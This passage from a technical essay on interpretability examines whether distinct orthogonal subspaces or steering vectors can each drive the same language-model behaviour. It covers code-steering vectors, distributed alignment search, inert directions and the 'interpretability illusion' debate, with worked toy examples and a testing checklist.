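3. Adjust it by gradient descent to bring the layer-16 average close to the target. After each step, project out the original vector and every vector found so far.
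4. Store the result and start again.

The search returned 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank towards zero. Early ones, such as the 1st, 14th and 129th, produced Python classes much like the original's. The 893rd produced something that looks like JavaScript. Around that point the vectors became less reliable, and the 894th gave an ordinary reply followed by a scrap of code. From about the 1,032nd onwards, most vectors produced no code.

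Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token predictions under each new vector with those under the original, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. Jacob G-W suspects that the swings occur because gradient descent sometimes misses vectors that do exist.

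The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. Their length stayed high until about the 700th vector and then fell gradually to zero. When Jacob G-W shortened some of the working vectors to length 7, they had no coding effect and the model responded normally.

Averaging the vectors gave a similar result. The average of the first 20 did not elicit code, but averages that Jacob G-W scaled back up did. This is consistent with the vectors' lengths. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, or about 4.5 for n = 20, and the individual vectors had already stopped eliciting code at length 7.

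At least 800 mutually perpendicular directions, about 40% of the maximum possible, can steer this model into writing code if the push is large enough. This doesn't establish that the model has 800 representations of code. Jacob G-W was unsure of the cause, and the possible explanations range from real redundancy to a component that all the vectors share. The divergence figures also come from the last token of the prompt used to fit the vectors. Jacob G-W reports that the behaviour carries over to other types of prompt, but gives no success rate.

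### Matching outputs or later activations

Matching later activations is practical because each run gives thousands of numbers to fit and nobody has to define or score the behaviour. But it restricts what the search can find. All of Jacob G-W's vectors were fitted to produce similar average activations at layer 16, so their similarity at that layer was imposed by the search and tells us nothing new about the model. The search would miss a second mechanism that stayed separate until layer 20, even if it produced equally good code. The new vector also has to reproduce the side effects of the original, such as a preference for one programming language.

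Searching for a vector that matches the model's outputs allows for separate routes to the same behaviour, but the optimiser may find a vector that scores well without producing the behaviour. For example, if the score is the probability of one word that usually begins a Python program, a vector may raise that probability and leave the model unable to write the second line. Scoring whole responses reduces this risk but takes more compute.

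A sensible compromise is to optimise for outputs and record the later activations without fitting them. If the activations still converge, that is evidence about the network, because the search did not optimise for it.

### Limiting the length

A search that doesn't limit the length of vectors can find ones that have little effect on the output for their length. Suppose the output depends on a + 0.1b. A search that is barred from changing a can still produce any effect a could by changing b ten times as much. If the experimenter records only whether the output changed, a and b look equivalent.

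The experimenter can fix the vector's length (as MELBO does), add a penalty for length to the loss, or leave the length free and report the shortest length that produces the target effect. The last option is the most informative because it lets the experimenter compare vectors that a fixed length would rule out. It requires testing each vector at several lengths, since a vector that works at length 20 may fail at length 7.

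The raw length of a push is also hard to interpret without knowing how much activations normally vary in that direction. A push of 20 is twice the usual variation if natural inputs move the coordinate by about 10, but 200 times the usual variation if they move it by about 0.1.

For interchange, which has no length to choose, a more general check is to compare the altered activations with natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this with the earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and used the distance between natural activations as a baseline. They also found that an extra loss term can keep altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing behavioural accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A second search could include such a term from the start, which would make any success harder to dismiss as an artefact of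 unnatural activations.

### Choosing the inputs

With few inputs, a search may succeed only because it has many free parameters. For a small push v, the change in one output number is roughly the dot product of v with g, the gradient of that number on that input. Requiring a particular change on each of n inputs therefore gives n linear equations in v. If the network has d dimensions and the search already excludes m of them, v has d − m free coordinates. The equations then have a solution whenever n is no larger than d − m, unless the gradients are linearly dependent or lie in the excluded directions.

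In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a search that only has to change one output number on one prompt will therefore almost always find a second vector, and a third, if it can make them long enough. Finding one starts to be informative when the inputs are numerous and varied enough that a solution isn't guaranteed. Jacob G-W's search also used a single prompt, but it was more demanding because its target at layer 16 consisted of 2,048 numbers.

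The test inputs should include new examples of the same kind and examples of a different kind, such as longer prompts or prompts on another subject. The experimenter should compare the two vectors input by input, because vectors with the same average effect could each succeed on a different half of the inputs and so not do the same job. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering is effective on average but that its effects vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviours.

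Measuring collateral damage requires a separate set of inputs on which the model's behaviour should not change. For an interchange of sentiment, these could be grammar or arithmetic questions. A second subspace that flips sentiment as often as the first but also ruins the model's answers to grammar questions passes only if the stated test did not cover grammar.

Every measurement also needs a comparison with random directions of the same size, and ideally with the same search on a network with random weights. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because gradient descent may just have stopped in the wrong place. Running the search from several random starts helps, but the experimenter should report every run and score the best one again on fresh inputs, since picking the best of several runs inflates its score.

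### A weakness of searching one at a time

*Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, presents a method for isolating projections of a network's activations that are sufficient for its behaviour. In a synthetic case study on multilayer perceptrons, several mutually orthogonal projections could each produce the same behaviour. The paper therefore warns against claiming that a projection is necessary.

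This is the closest published match to causal degeneracy when sufficiency is the test. It uses synthetic tasks, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is in language models.

Searching for one sufficient subspace at a time can miss cases of this kind. The adding reader from the previous section outputs the sign of a + b, where a and b both hold y. Either copy is enough by itself, but a search for the single best direction will choose the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. Keeping only the diagonal preserves the whole sum of 2y, while keeping only a or b preserves half of it.

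Once the diagonal is excluded, only (1, −1)/√2 is left. Its coordinate is zero on every ordinary input because a and b are equal, so the second search fails. The experimenter would conclude that the network has one location, although it has two copies and each is sufficient.

Learning both subspaces together avoids this. The experimenter constrains them to be orthogonal and trains each to produce the behaviour alone, using the loss of whichever does worse. In the toy example, if the first direction is (cos θ, sin θ) and the second is perpendicular to it, keeping only the first gives a sum of (cos θ + sin θ)²y and keeping only the second gives (cos θ − sin θ)²y, which add up to 2y for every θ.

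| First direction | Sum when keeping only the first | Sum when keeping only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Along a (θ = 0°) | 1.00y | 1.00y |
| θ = 30° | 1.87y | 0.13y |
| Diagonal (θ = 45°) | 2.00y | 0 |

The weaker of the two directions does best at θ = 0°, where the search recovers a and b. At θ = 30°, both directions still give the correct sign, even though the second preserves less than a tenth as much of the sum as the first. Counting only correct answers would make them look equal, which is another reason to record the size of the effect.

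Joint searches also have a drawback, because the experimenter has to choose the number of subspaces in advance. For an unknown network, it makes sense to run both kinds of search. If the one-at-a-time search finds no second subspace, that result is inconclusive when the first subspace could contain several copies.

### Repeating DAS

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace for interchange interventions, and the same constraint can be built into it. Let the columns of U₁ span the first subspace, which has k dimensions. Let Q be a matrix whose d − k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything orthogonal to it. The second search then goes as follows:

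1. Learn a rotation matrix S with d − k rows and columns, and let U₂ be the first k₂ columns of QS.
2. For each pair of inputs, replace the base activation with h_base + U₂U₂ᵀ(h_source − h_base) and run the remaining layers.
3. Adjust S by gradient descent until the outputs match the answers of the hypothesised algorithm as closely as possible, with U₁ and the network's weights frozen.
4. Score U₂ on new pairs.

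Every column of QS is perpendicular to the first subspace, so the search stays perpendicular to it without needing a correction after each step.

Geiger and colleagues used a similar two-stage procedure for a different purpose. They held the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside the first subspace, to see whether its contents broke down into simpler parts. In BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that scored 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this subspace broke down almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with a score of 0.98, so it represented each word rather than the relation between them.

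A second subspace may also pass the interchange test because it carries the inputs from which later layers compute the variable. It would then count as a second location under that test, but not as a second copy of the computed variable, so it is worth checking both subspaces for this before comparing them.

The size of the first subspace also affects the second search. If the first subspace is too small, part of the variable lies outside it, and a second search may return that remainder as if it were another location. In Geiger and colleagues' small network for judging pairs of objects, the first-layer score rose from 0.88 with 1 dimension per variable to 0.97 with 2 and 1.00 with 8. If the first subspace is too large, it may include the second location. In that network, 8 dimensions for each of two variables fill the whole 16-dimensional layer.

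Plain DAS leaves the size of the subspace to the experimenter. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns the size along with the rotation by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. The learned subspace can still contain two copies if including both improves the score.

The bigger difficulty is that a second run of DAS should usually fail, even in a network with a perfect backup, because of the limit on interchange scores in the previous section. Once one subspace scores close to 1 on pairs with different answers, a disjoint one can score high only if the rest of the activation counteracts it.

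That limit applies while the first subspace is intact. To look for a backup, the experimenter can hold the first subspace at its average, μ, while swapping the second:

h_new = h_base − P₁(h_base − μ) + P₂(h_source − h_base)

where P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto the two subspaces. In the fallback reader, which uses b only when a is 0, suppose the first search found a. A plain swap of b has no effect there. With a held at its average of 0, swapping b from −1 into +1 gives (0, −1), and the output changes to −1 as required. In the single-copy reader, both versions fail, as they should.

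Success in this modified test shows only that the second subspace can carry the variable when the first is ablated, which is a narrower claim than success in the plain test supports. Reports of the result should say so. The modified search also needs its own random-weights baseline, because the extra ablation changes the result expected by chance.

### Representational independence

Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other later in the network. Ablating one leaves the other's coordinate unchanged at that layer, but the next layer may read the first direction and write to the second. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore define a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating either one leaves unchanged how strongly the other appears in the network's activations.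 In symbols, for every layer l under study,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

and the same must hold with λ and μ exchanged. Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l, and the ablation is applied again after each layer, so that later layers can't restore the direction.

For example, suppose an activation of length 10 has a coordinate of 1 along each of two orthogonal directions, λ and μ, and the next layer adds the μ coordinate to the λ coordinate. In a normal run, the λ coordinate becomes 2, and the cosine between λ and the activation is about 0.20. With μ ablated, the λ coordinate stays at 1 and the cosine is about 0.10, so the two directions are not representationally independent even though they are orthogonal.

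Exact equality is too strict a test in practice. Even if the next layer did nothing, ablating μ would slightly shorten the activation and raise its cosine with λ from 0.1000 to 0.1005. Researchers therefore need a tolerance here as well, and they need to compare the change with the one caused by ablating a random direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several representationally independent directions for refusal, the behaviour of declining a request, though the effect weakened as they sought more of them. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than orthogonality alone, because it rules out that ablating one direction works by suppressing the other. But representational independence compares how strongly the directions appear, not what later layers do with them, so two independent directions could still affect the output through the same third direction.

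## How to tell a second subspace from a shared direction or an inert one

Two perpendicular vectors that steer a model in the same way may both work by pushing the activation along the same third direction. The rest of each vector would then be inert, meaning that it has no effect on the output, and the two vectors would not be separate locations.

### How many perpendicular vectors can share a direction

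If the effect of adding a vector v is linear in v, it depends only on v's coordinate along the unit gradient direction d. This coordinate is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between v and d.

In three dimensions, let d be (1, 0, 0). The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but both have coordinate 1 along d, so they have the same effect. Each consists of d plus an inert part. Any third vector perpendicular to both has the form (0, 0, x), which has no effect.

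The same limit holds in any number of dimensions. If v₁ to vₘ are perpendicular unit vectors, their cosines with d are the coordinates of d along them, and the squares of those coordinates can't add up to more than the squared length of d:

cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ ≤ 1

If m mutually orthogonal vectors each have a cosine of at least δ with a direction d, then mδ² ≤ 1, so m is at most 1/δ². At most 4 such vectors can have a cosine of 0.5 with d, 11 can have 0.3, and 100 can have 0.1. For 800 vectors, δ can be at most about 0.035, which is an angle of about 88 degrees.

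A longer vector can give the same push along d with a smaller cosine. Suppose the effect needs a fixed push along d, and a vector of length 7 whose cosine with d is c gives just enough. The push is then 7c, so a vector of length 20 needs a cosine of only 7c/20. At most (20/(7c))² mutually perpendicular vectors of length 20 can meet that condition, so 800 of them can do so only if c is about 0.10 or less.

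### Explaining the 800 code vectors

Those lengths come from Jacob G-W's experiment, in which over 800 perpendicular vectors of length about 20 made a small chat model write code, as the original vector did at length 7. A commenter on the post proposed that the model has one true code direction and that every vector has a component along it, with a cosine of perhaps 0.3. The bound rules out that figure, because at most 11 perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction.

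Another commenter derived a similar bound that also covers nearly perpendicular vectors. With cosines of up to 0.01 between the vectors, it allows 23 of them at δ = 0.3, and for 800 exactly perpendicular vectors it gives δ ≤ 0.05. Both figures are too high because the derivation counts each pair of vectors once instead of twice when it expands the square of a sum. Correcting this gives 12 vectors and δ ≤ 0.035, in line with the simpler argument above.

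A single code direction d is therefore possible only if all the vectors, including the original, are nearly perpendicular to it. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with d, so 0.035 is only 1.6 times the typical value. If such a direction exists, about 5% of random vectors of length 20 should push towards code at least as hard as the fitted ones need to, and more than 5% if the required push is smaller than the bound allows. If a few hundred random vectors of that length almost never produced code, a single linear direction could not explain the result.

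When Jacob G-W averaged the vectors, the plain average of 20 produced no code, and the average of two produced code only some of the time. These results already count against the linear account. Averaging vectors also averages their coordinates along d, so if each of the 20 has a large enough coordinate to produce code, their average does too, even though its length is only about 4.5. The model's normalisation steps, which rescale activations to a standard length, don't explain the failures. Averaging cancels much of the inert part, which shortens the activation, so the coordinate along d should be larger after rescaling.

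At the other extreme, each vector could have its own mechanism with its own threshold. An average of 20 vectors, scaled back up to length 20, contains each of them at length 4.5. The individual vectors that Jacob G-W shortened to length 7 had already stopped working, so the rescaled average should fail, but it produced code.

A downstream computation that sums the squared coordinates within some large subspace would fit all these results. A push of length 20 inside the subspace gives 400 in any direction, a push of length 7 gives 49, and the plain average of 20 vectors gives 20.

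| Push | One linear direction | Separate thresholds | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, length 20 | code | code | code | code |
| The same vector, length 7 | no code | no code | no code | no code |
| Plain average of 20 | code | no code | no code | no code |
| Average rescaled to length 20 | code | no code | code | code |
| One vector, reversed | no code | no code | code | untested |

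Many other non-linear functions would also fit the first four rows. The last row shows how easy it would be to rule this one out.

Another suggestion in the comments was that each vector promotes one token that is common in code, and the model then continues the program. The vectors would then do different jobs that produce similar text. But the first 700 or so vectors gave almost the same next-token predictions as the original vector, at least on the prompt used to fit them, so they were probably not promoting different first tokens.

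The most direct evidence comes from a commenter who added the vectors at layer 8 on a new prompt, about feeding a cat, and compared the activations at layer 16. Different code vectors produced highly similar activations, while random vectors did not. The last vectors in the series, which often fail to produce code, also produced less similar activations. Jacob G-W's search had forced the activations to match at layer 16, but only on a different prompt. So the perpendicular inputs seem to merge into nearly the same direction by layer 16, which makes 800 separate representations of code very unlikely. The model is still causally degenerate at layer 8 if the test is steering with vectors of length 20.

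If this merging were linear, most directions would have to be nearly inert. A vector of length 20 that has a cosine of 0.035 with d has a coordinate of about 0.7 along d and nearly its full length in other directions. For two such vectors to cause changes at layer 16 that have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the layers in between would have to amplify d about 85 times as much as the rest.

### Non-linear readers and shared bottlenecks

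When the computation that reads them is non-linear, many directions can each produce the same effect without sharing a component. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a case of this in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model. The experimenters added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. If the answer depended on one linear direction, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger a "yes". Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors triggered a "yes" in 23.3% of cases.

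The experimenters also removed the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts. Three perpendicular directions in what remained could still trigger detection, each with either sign. Different vectors activated different features in the layers just after the injection, but these features suppressed a common set of later "gate" features that promote the answer "no". Resetting the top gates to their unsteered values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Many directions at the injection layer can therefore trigger detection, but most of their effect passes through the same later features.

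Directions that have similar steering effects may do so because they overlap, as studies of refusal illustrate. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions give comparable control. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and found that steering along them had similar effects. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, although some pairs were close to perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, each direction would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so steering along any one of them would mostly move activations along the component they share. Joad and colleagues also found a small core of features common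 to the different kinds of refusal.

At the reported steering strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones, rates so close to the ceiling that they hide differences between the directions. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had no visible effect, since the model refused 50% of that test set with or without it. Ablation separated the directions much better. When Joad and colleagues removed a single direction from Qwen, between 0.9% and 73.5% of its refusals of harmful requests disappeared, depending on the direction.

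### Inert directions

An inert part can also make one working vector look like infinitely many. Proposition 1 of Venkatesh and Kurapath states this in terms of the logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For a small push of strength α,

logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β. To this approximation, all the vectors v + βv₀ produce the same outputs, so nobody can recover v from the model's behaviour alone.

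The proposition is correct, but it doesn't provide a second working subspace. Let v be (1, 0) and v₀ be (0, 10), and suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate. Then v + v₀ = (1, 10) steers exactly as well as v, although it lies 84 degrees away. The lines through v and v + v₀ share only the zero vector, so they would meet the definition of causal degeneracy under a steering test. But v₀ has no effect on the output, so the effect of the sum comes entirely from v. Researchers can avoid counting such pairs by comparing the vectors' effects, Jv and J(v + v₀), before comparing the vectors themselves.

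This is closely related to the shared-direction case. If two perpendicular vectors have the same effect on a linear reader, their difference is inert.

A language model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so J can have full rank, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on J having a low effective rank, which means that many directions have almost no effect. But the effect of pushing along such a direction grows with the length of the push, so a direction with almost no effect at length 1 may have a noticeable one at length 20.

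The null space also changes with the input, so v₀ is inert in general only if it lies in the null space of J for every input. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the output responds to small pushes in each direction, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a given input, the sensitivity was concentrated in few directions, with a median effective number between 23 and 47 depending on the model, so about 99% of the space was nearly inert for that input. But the sensitive directions varied from one context to another. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions and an effective number of about 25, so if the sensitive directions never overlapped between inputs, fewer than 150 inputs would be enough for every direction to matter on at least one of them. The directions surely do overlap, so the common null space may be large, but we can't determine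 its size from measurements on one prompt.

Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that best promotes a given concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. The gradient d in the bound above therefore depends on the input. Two perpendicular vectors that work on different prompts may each align with a different gradient, so it helps to test whether each works on the other's prompts.

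### Testing the inference from small differences

Venkatesh and Kurapath modified each steering vector by adding random vectors perpendicular to it, using ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts. Trait scores changed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.131 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (the figures for Qwen's individual traits average 0.134). The researchers treat scores that differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations as equivalent.

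In this test the random vectors had length 1, while v kept its original length. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. Almost any network would give similar outputs for v and the changed vector, whether or not the added vector is inert.

An appendix to the paper matches the lengths and shows that the added vectors are far from inert. In Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 41 to 118. In Llama, the additional movement was 54–84% of that caused by v.

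Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v changes the activation by the difference between two nearly perpendicular vectors, which is about √2 times as long as either one. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios for Qwen, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this, so they aren't evidence of a null space.

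The paper also estimates the null space without using J, by counting the directions in which activations vary appreciably over 200 prompts (57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen) and treating the rest as inert. But the output may depend on a direction in which ordinary activations never vary, as it does when a push activates a dormant pathway. The authors acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of null space coincide. Their percentages also don't match their counts, since 57 directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% of the space inert, not the 94.3% they report.

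A small effect size also does not establish equivalence. With 100 independent scores per condition, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of 0.12 standard deviations runs from about −0.16 to 0.40. Chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.11, so the results are compatible with either no difference or a moderate one. In an equivalence test, the experimenter fixes a margin in advance and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With independent scores, a margin of 0.2 and a 90% interval, passing the test takes at least 136 prompts per condition, even if the observed difference is zero. Scoring both vectors on the same prompts and analysing the pairs can reduce that number.

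Some of the paper's other results exceed its threshold. With 50 perpendicular directions per trait, the average difference was 0.27 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. In a test across several kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would normally make it smaller.

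They compared two methods of extracting a direction. One takes the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, and the other takes the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the resulting directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, could as easily have been 0.54.

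That case is hard to interpret without an unsteered run. If the two vectors have the same length and only the coordinate along the first matters, the second would push sentiment the wrong way with 0.54 times the strength, and the gap between their effects would be 1.54 times the first vector's effect. The observed gap was 0.19 standard deviations, so the first vector would have moved sentiment by only 0.12. Either the vectors had little effect or they worked through different routes. The paper reports unsteered scores for v and for v plus a perpendicular vector, but not for the principal component.

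### Reading and writing directions

Even one concept with one location can give a researcher two quite different directions, because the direction that carries the concept is usually not the best one for detecting it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain this with a model in which an activation is the sum of a signal and a distractor:

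h = as + be

Here s is the writing direction, a is the strength of the concept, e is the direction of some unrelated content, and b is the amount of that content. A reading direction w must recover a for every value of b, so w · s = 1 and w · e = 0.

Let s be (1, 0) and e be (1, 1). The only vector that meets both conditions is w = (1, −1), at 45 degrees to s. With a = 3 and b = 2, the activation is (5, 2). Reading along w gives 5 − 2 = 3, which is correct, while reading along s gives 5, because the distractor also has a component along s.

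For steering, the advantage shifts from the reading direction w to s. Adding s raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. Adding w raises a by 2 but also lowers b by 1, because w = (1, −1) = 2s − e.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best directions for probing are also the best for steering in three models from different families. They built a series of directions from a probe adjusted for the variation within each class to the plain difference between the class averages. They then compared how strongly each direction steered when all had the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral text. At the main layer, the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference in averages than the best probe was. The best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations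 of layer, model and concept. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the difference in averages.

A probe direction can also contain a large inert part. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions the output is most sensitive to, median steering scores improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

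The angle between the direction that detects a concept and the direction that controls it can be much wider than 45 degrees. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the individual dimensions that detect a concept barely overlap with those that drive its output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied whether Gemma 2-2B-it distinguishes real entities from invented ones, such as a country called Norlandia. They built two detectors by different methods. Both separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. Adding one of them reduced the model's fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%, while adding the other increased fabrication. Two nearly perpendicular detectors therefore aren't evidence that the network could get the information it acts on from two places.

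Galeone and colleagues also warn against using the angle between a detector and a steering vector as a test. The cosine was near zero for some behaviours that were easy to steer and for some that were not.

### A checklist for two candidate vectors

1. Test each vector alone, and compare it with no steering and with random vectors of the same length.
2. Compare the vectors at the same length, over several lengths, and below the strength at which both reach the ceiling. If one needs to be much longer, also compare them at the same side effect on neutral text.
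3. Estimate the gradient of the behaviour on inputs that the search did not use. Remove each vector's component along it, restore the original length and test again. If neither vector still works, they probably shared that direction. A remainder that works needs another explanation, such as a non-linear reader or a different gradient on some inputs.
4. Reverse each vector, and try the plain average of the two as well as the rescaled one. With a single linear direction, reversal should undo the effect and the plain average should preserve it.
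5. Test any supposedly inert part alone, at full length and on varied inputs. To call two vectors equivalent, set the margin beforehand and report the whole confidence interval.
6. At each later layer, subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one and compare the two vectors' changes input by input. Subtraction matters because two runs on the same prompt have similar activations anyway. If the changes become parallel, record the layer where it happens, because from there on the vectors share a route. Also check representational independence, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

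## How to check that the network itself uses the second subspace

Even if swapping the contents of the second subspace found by a search between inputs changes the output as required, the network may never use that subspace on ordinary inputs, because the swap can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. A search that excludes the first subspace and selects only for the effect on the output is especially prone to it.

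### How a swap switches on a silent route

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first carries the feature, as +1 or −1 depending on the input, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation be (1, 0), and swap along v = (1, 1)/√2. The base's coordinate along v is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, so the swap adds √2v = (1, 1) to the base, giving (0, 1).

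| What the experimenter swaps | Result | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping the whole space between two inputs doesn't change the output, but swapping only a direction v inside it does. This happens because v varies between inputs through its disconnected component and affects the output through its dormant component. If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the swap shifts the dormant coordinate by the inputs' difference along the disconnected direction times cos α sin α. That product is largest at 45 degrees, so an optimiser that maximises the effect will tend towards an equal mixture of the two directions.

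Makelov and colleagues also give a three-unit network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. With x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, swapping h₃ gives an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two directions are perpendicular and both pass the interchange test perfectly, so the network is causally degenerate under that test, as in the A + B − R arrangement described earlier. But swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives the activation (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, because h₂ is always 0 on ordinary inputs and the output comes entirely from h₃.

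### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier circuit analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the last token, and heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

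Using DAS, they trained one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and a new sentence template. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, each swap removed, and how often the answer flipped. A percentage above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

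| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

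Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but swapping a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions is inert, meaning that changes within it don't affect the MLP's output. The inert part of the DAS direction has length 0.65 and the rest has length 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

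In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues drew random MLP weights and trained a DAS direction on the resulting activations. They then swapped activations along that direction and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference even more than the original direction had. So a layer that has learned nothing about names still contains such a direction, as long as it sits between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it.

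They expect the same in any MLP between the component that writes a feature and the one that reads it. The output matrix has full rank, so some combination of hidden units can push the residual stream in any direction, which supplies the dormant half. The hidden activations also keep most of the information in the residual stream, even in the inert dimensions, which supplies the disconnected half.

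For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swaps along these directions often changed the answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the inert part of each direction, and swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect. These results also help explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction closely imitated ROME's edits, but it failed almost completely without the direction's inert part.

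### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that testing a direction by removing its inert part would also class directions that everyone accepts as illusions. In the three-unit network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so h₃ = (0, 0, 1) splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the earlier inputs, 1 and 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but by their calculation swapping only the remainder changes it from 1 to 1.8. This is a fifth of the full change, so h₃ would count as an illusion.

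They conclude more generally that a direction that faithfully follows the natural variation in activations will usually have an inert part. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and nothing keeps that variation out of the null space.

The general point is right, but the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remainder at its shortened length of 0.45. Swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the rescaled test is no more useful here, because it also gives 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. It separates the two directions only if we treat h₁ and h₂ as one component and h₃ as another. Removing the inert h₁ from (1, 1, 0)/√2 then leaves h₂, which is always 0, while h₃ has no inert part to remove.

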